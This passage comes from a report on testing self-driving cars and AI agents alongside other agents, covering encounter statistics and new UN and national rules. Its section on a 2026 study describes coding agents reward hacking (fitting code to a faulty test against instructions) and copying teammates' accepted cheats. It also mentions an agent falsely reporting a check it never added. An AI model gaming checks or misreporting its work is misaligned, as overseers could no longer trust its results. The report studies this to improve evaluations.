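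| Under shared failure | A whole fleet or team, with a common service down | Queues and blockages that no single agent causes |

The work should stay the same from stage to stage where possible, as it did in Khatua and colleagues' coding tests.

A system tested with copies of itself is likely to look better than it is. Hayler and colleagues point out that companies may tune their models to work well with other instances of themselves, since their products use such teams. The tunnel game showed that even programs written by the same model can clash, so a tester should include older versions from the same company among the unfamiliar agents.

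For the last stage, the number of agents matters more than how well each one drives. Suppose that in a blackout like San Francisco's, each car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks the staff for help at one in ten. Staff who can answer 20 requests a minute could keep up with 1,000 cars. A rehearsal with 500 cars would show no delay, but with 1,500 cars the queue would grow until the power came back.

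At every stage after the solo baseline, a tester should record at least collisions and deadlocks. Both are simple to define, as long as the tester sets how long a standoff must last to count as a deadlock.

*Delay imposed on others* needs a reference point. Suppose an oncoming car needs 12 seconds to get through a narrow street when it is alone. If one program steered both it and the tested car, the oncoming car would need 18 seconds, because it would have to let the tested car through. If it takes 25 seconds when the two cars actually meet, the tested car has imposed a delay of 7 seconds. The other 6 seconds are due to the narrow road.

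A *broken commitment* is a signal or promise that the agent doesn't keep. The car in the Munich simulator broke one when it moved aside to yield and then drove on, and so did the coding agent that reported adding a check that wasn't in the merged program. The tester counts the commitments an agent makes and the share it breaks. A car can score perfectly on all four measures by pulling over for everyone, so the result also has to include its own progress.

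### How many encounters are enough

The number of pairings to test grows quickly with the number of programs. Counting each program with itself, n programs form n(n + 1)/2 pairings. Three operators with one program each have 6 pairings, while ten operators with three live versions each have 30 programs and 465 pairings.

Each pairing needs enough encounters to detect a rare failure. If a pairing deadlocks with probability p, the chance of seeing no deadlock in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 encounters, all without a deadlock. The total is about 180,000 encounters for 6 pairings and just under 14 million for 465.

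The requirement is strict enough that a pairing with a true deadlock rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a deadlock. A fairer test would allow a few deadlocks and run longer. If it allowed one deadlock, it would need about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim.

Testing more pairings also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. A pairing that deadlocks on average once in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing a test of about 30,000 encounters, so if all 465 pairings were that bad, about 23 would pass. Keeping the chance that any bad pairing passes to 5% takes about 91,000 encounters per pairing, three times as many.

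Each time an operator replaces a version, the new one has to be tested with the 29 other programs and with itself, which takes another 900,000 encounters. If all ten operators release a version every month, they need 9 million encounters a month.

These figures also hold only if the encounters differ. Two programs without randomness will do the same thing every time they meet in the same scene, so 30,000 repeats of one scene provide no more evidence than a single encounter.

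Estimating an average takes much less testing than estimating the rate of a rare event. If the delay a car imposes varies between encounters with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 900 encounters are enough to estimate the average to within 0.2 seconds. A tester could therefore measure the average delay in every pairing long before pinning down the deadlock rate, and then run the most tests on the pairings with the longest delays.

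### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some failures of agents in groups are so common that a few dozen trials would expose them, if the trials include other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by cheating. He gave agents programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. He told the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the job as specified.

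When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The model and the rule were the same in both cases, so testing the agent alone would have missed nearly all of the problem.

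Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Vaid suggests that the label may work as permission, and agents often gave it as their reason. Vaid also suggests that agents can learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats too.

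The timing of warnings mattered. When an honest agent warned in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team first.

Cheating also carried over to new work within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. But when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, one planted cheater led 30% of the other agents to cheat within four rounds when honest agents stayed silent, yet none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

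One model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for about 80% of the 20,111 agents. Every task had a test that agents could pass only by cheating, so ordinary projects should tempt them less often. The effect varied greatly between models. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open ones, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A tester who ran both kinds of model in a team would quickly see the difference.

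The agents in these teams adapted to one another very well, but in ways their instructions prohibited. Tests that pair agents with partners should therefore measure whether agents still follow their rules, as well as whether they get the work done.

### What regulators require

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep reporting on performance once the vehicles are in use. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

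The rules come in two versions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and the other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists the binding version as number 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may refer to the two versions. In the US, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) treats adoption as a separate national process, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

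Under both versions, the manufacturer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an authority reviews it. Neither version sets a standard test that every car must pass. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template relied on a safety assurance approach instead of stated performance figures.

Only one paragraph of the drafts deals with interaction, and it forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance on what this means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises it as permitting normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road or waiting at an unprotected turn, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. The proposal explains the limit by giving examples of what is allowed. It would help a regulator excuse a car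 that makes others slow down once, but would be less useful for judging one that makes every driver it meets wait an extra second.

The competent and careful driver standard also leaves manufacturers considerable room for interpretation. Under another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, and no single approach would be presumed better. Two companies could model the careful driver differently but both conclude that she yields on a narrow street when in doubt. Both companies could pass their reviews, and their cars could still get stuck facing each other on such a street, with neither moving.

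The requirements that UN News and Inside Global Tech describe do not include testing how a car interacts with another manufacturer's cars. But Inside Global Tech expects regulators to check that a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Since a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla have already been in a standoff with each other, an authority could argue that such encounters are foreseeable and ask for evidence about them without a rule change.

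Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. It calls for a statement of safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't say how to test one company's vehicles alongside another's, but it creates inspectors who can investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to learn from them, without assigning blame. An inspector with access to both cars' software logs could establish why a standoff happened, which a bystander's video can't.

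California's rules concentrate on what happens after deployment. They include the new reports on immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and a 2024 state law that lets police notify a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law and lets emergency officials order fleets out of an area. The powers in that law would help in a blackout.

There is less testing of how language-model agents behave around other agents. In July 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes published a joint test of agents working alone, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Vaid recommends that evaluations of the most capable models let agents see one another's graded work. Developers could add this to existing tests by placing a record of that work in the agent's folder.

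### Cost, realism and the case for rules

Running 14 million encounters would be impractical on a test track but could cost very little in simulation. If each encounter took two minutes on a track, including the reset, a single pairing would take 1,000 hours, and all 465 would take about 160 years of eight-hour days. In simulation, if each of two cars drove 200 metres per encounter, the 14 million encounters would total about 5.6 million kilometres and cost less than $30 at the price Apple's researchers quoted for GIGAFLOW.

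But that price is for a small network in a simple simulator. A robotaxi's full software processes camera and laser data and would cost far more to run. Companies would also have to lend their software to competitors or a neutral laboratory, and they may object to that more than to the expense. A laboratory could run sealed copies that accept descriptions of the scene and return movements, so nobody would see the code. These tests would miss perception errors, including those that lead to broken commitments, so they could not replace tests with whole vehicles.

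Testers can also reduce the number of pairings by including only versions that meet in practice. If only three of the ten operators work in a city, their nine versions make 45 pairings instead of 465.

The harder objection is that simulated partners may not be realistic. The two nuPlan studies ranked the same planners in opposite orders because their simulated drivers differed, and more simulation would not settle which order holds on a real street. Pairing real programs with each other avoids part of the problem, since the partner is the same software that will be on the road. Human partners can't be reproduced this way. Staged trials with people are small, and people behave differently when they know somebody will stop the machine, as pedestrians did when they tested Soni and Fox's safety passenger. The best evidence on human partners will probably come from cautious early deployment, provided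 companies record standoffs and delays as well as crashes.

The third objection is that the industry should agree on rules instead of testing every combination. Airlines don't need to test every pair of aircraft, because all the collision-avoidance units follow one protocol. With a similar rule for narrow streets, each of the 30 programs would have to show that it follows the rule, which takes 30 tests instead of 465. At 30,000 encounters per test, that is 900,000 in total.

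The rule would have to produce an answer even when the cars perceive the scene slightly differently. Cars are much less likely to disagree about something fixed, such as the direction of travel on a marked street, than about who arrived first. Hayler and colleagues' shared text of principles is a looser version of the same idea. They compare it to the written constitutions that some developers use to make models follow common safety standards. A designer would still have to test the agents in pairs to discover side effects such as the long waits at the bridge.

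A shared rule would mainly replace the stage of testing with unfamiliar agents. Not all human drivers will know the rule, and cars running older software may not have it, so testers would still need to check what each car does when another driver or car doesn't follow it. They would also need to check what a whole fleet does when the service it depends on goes down.
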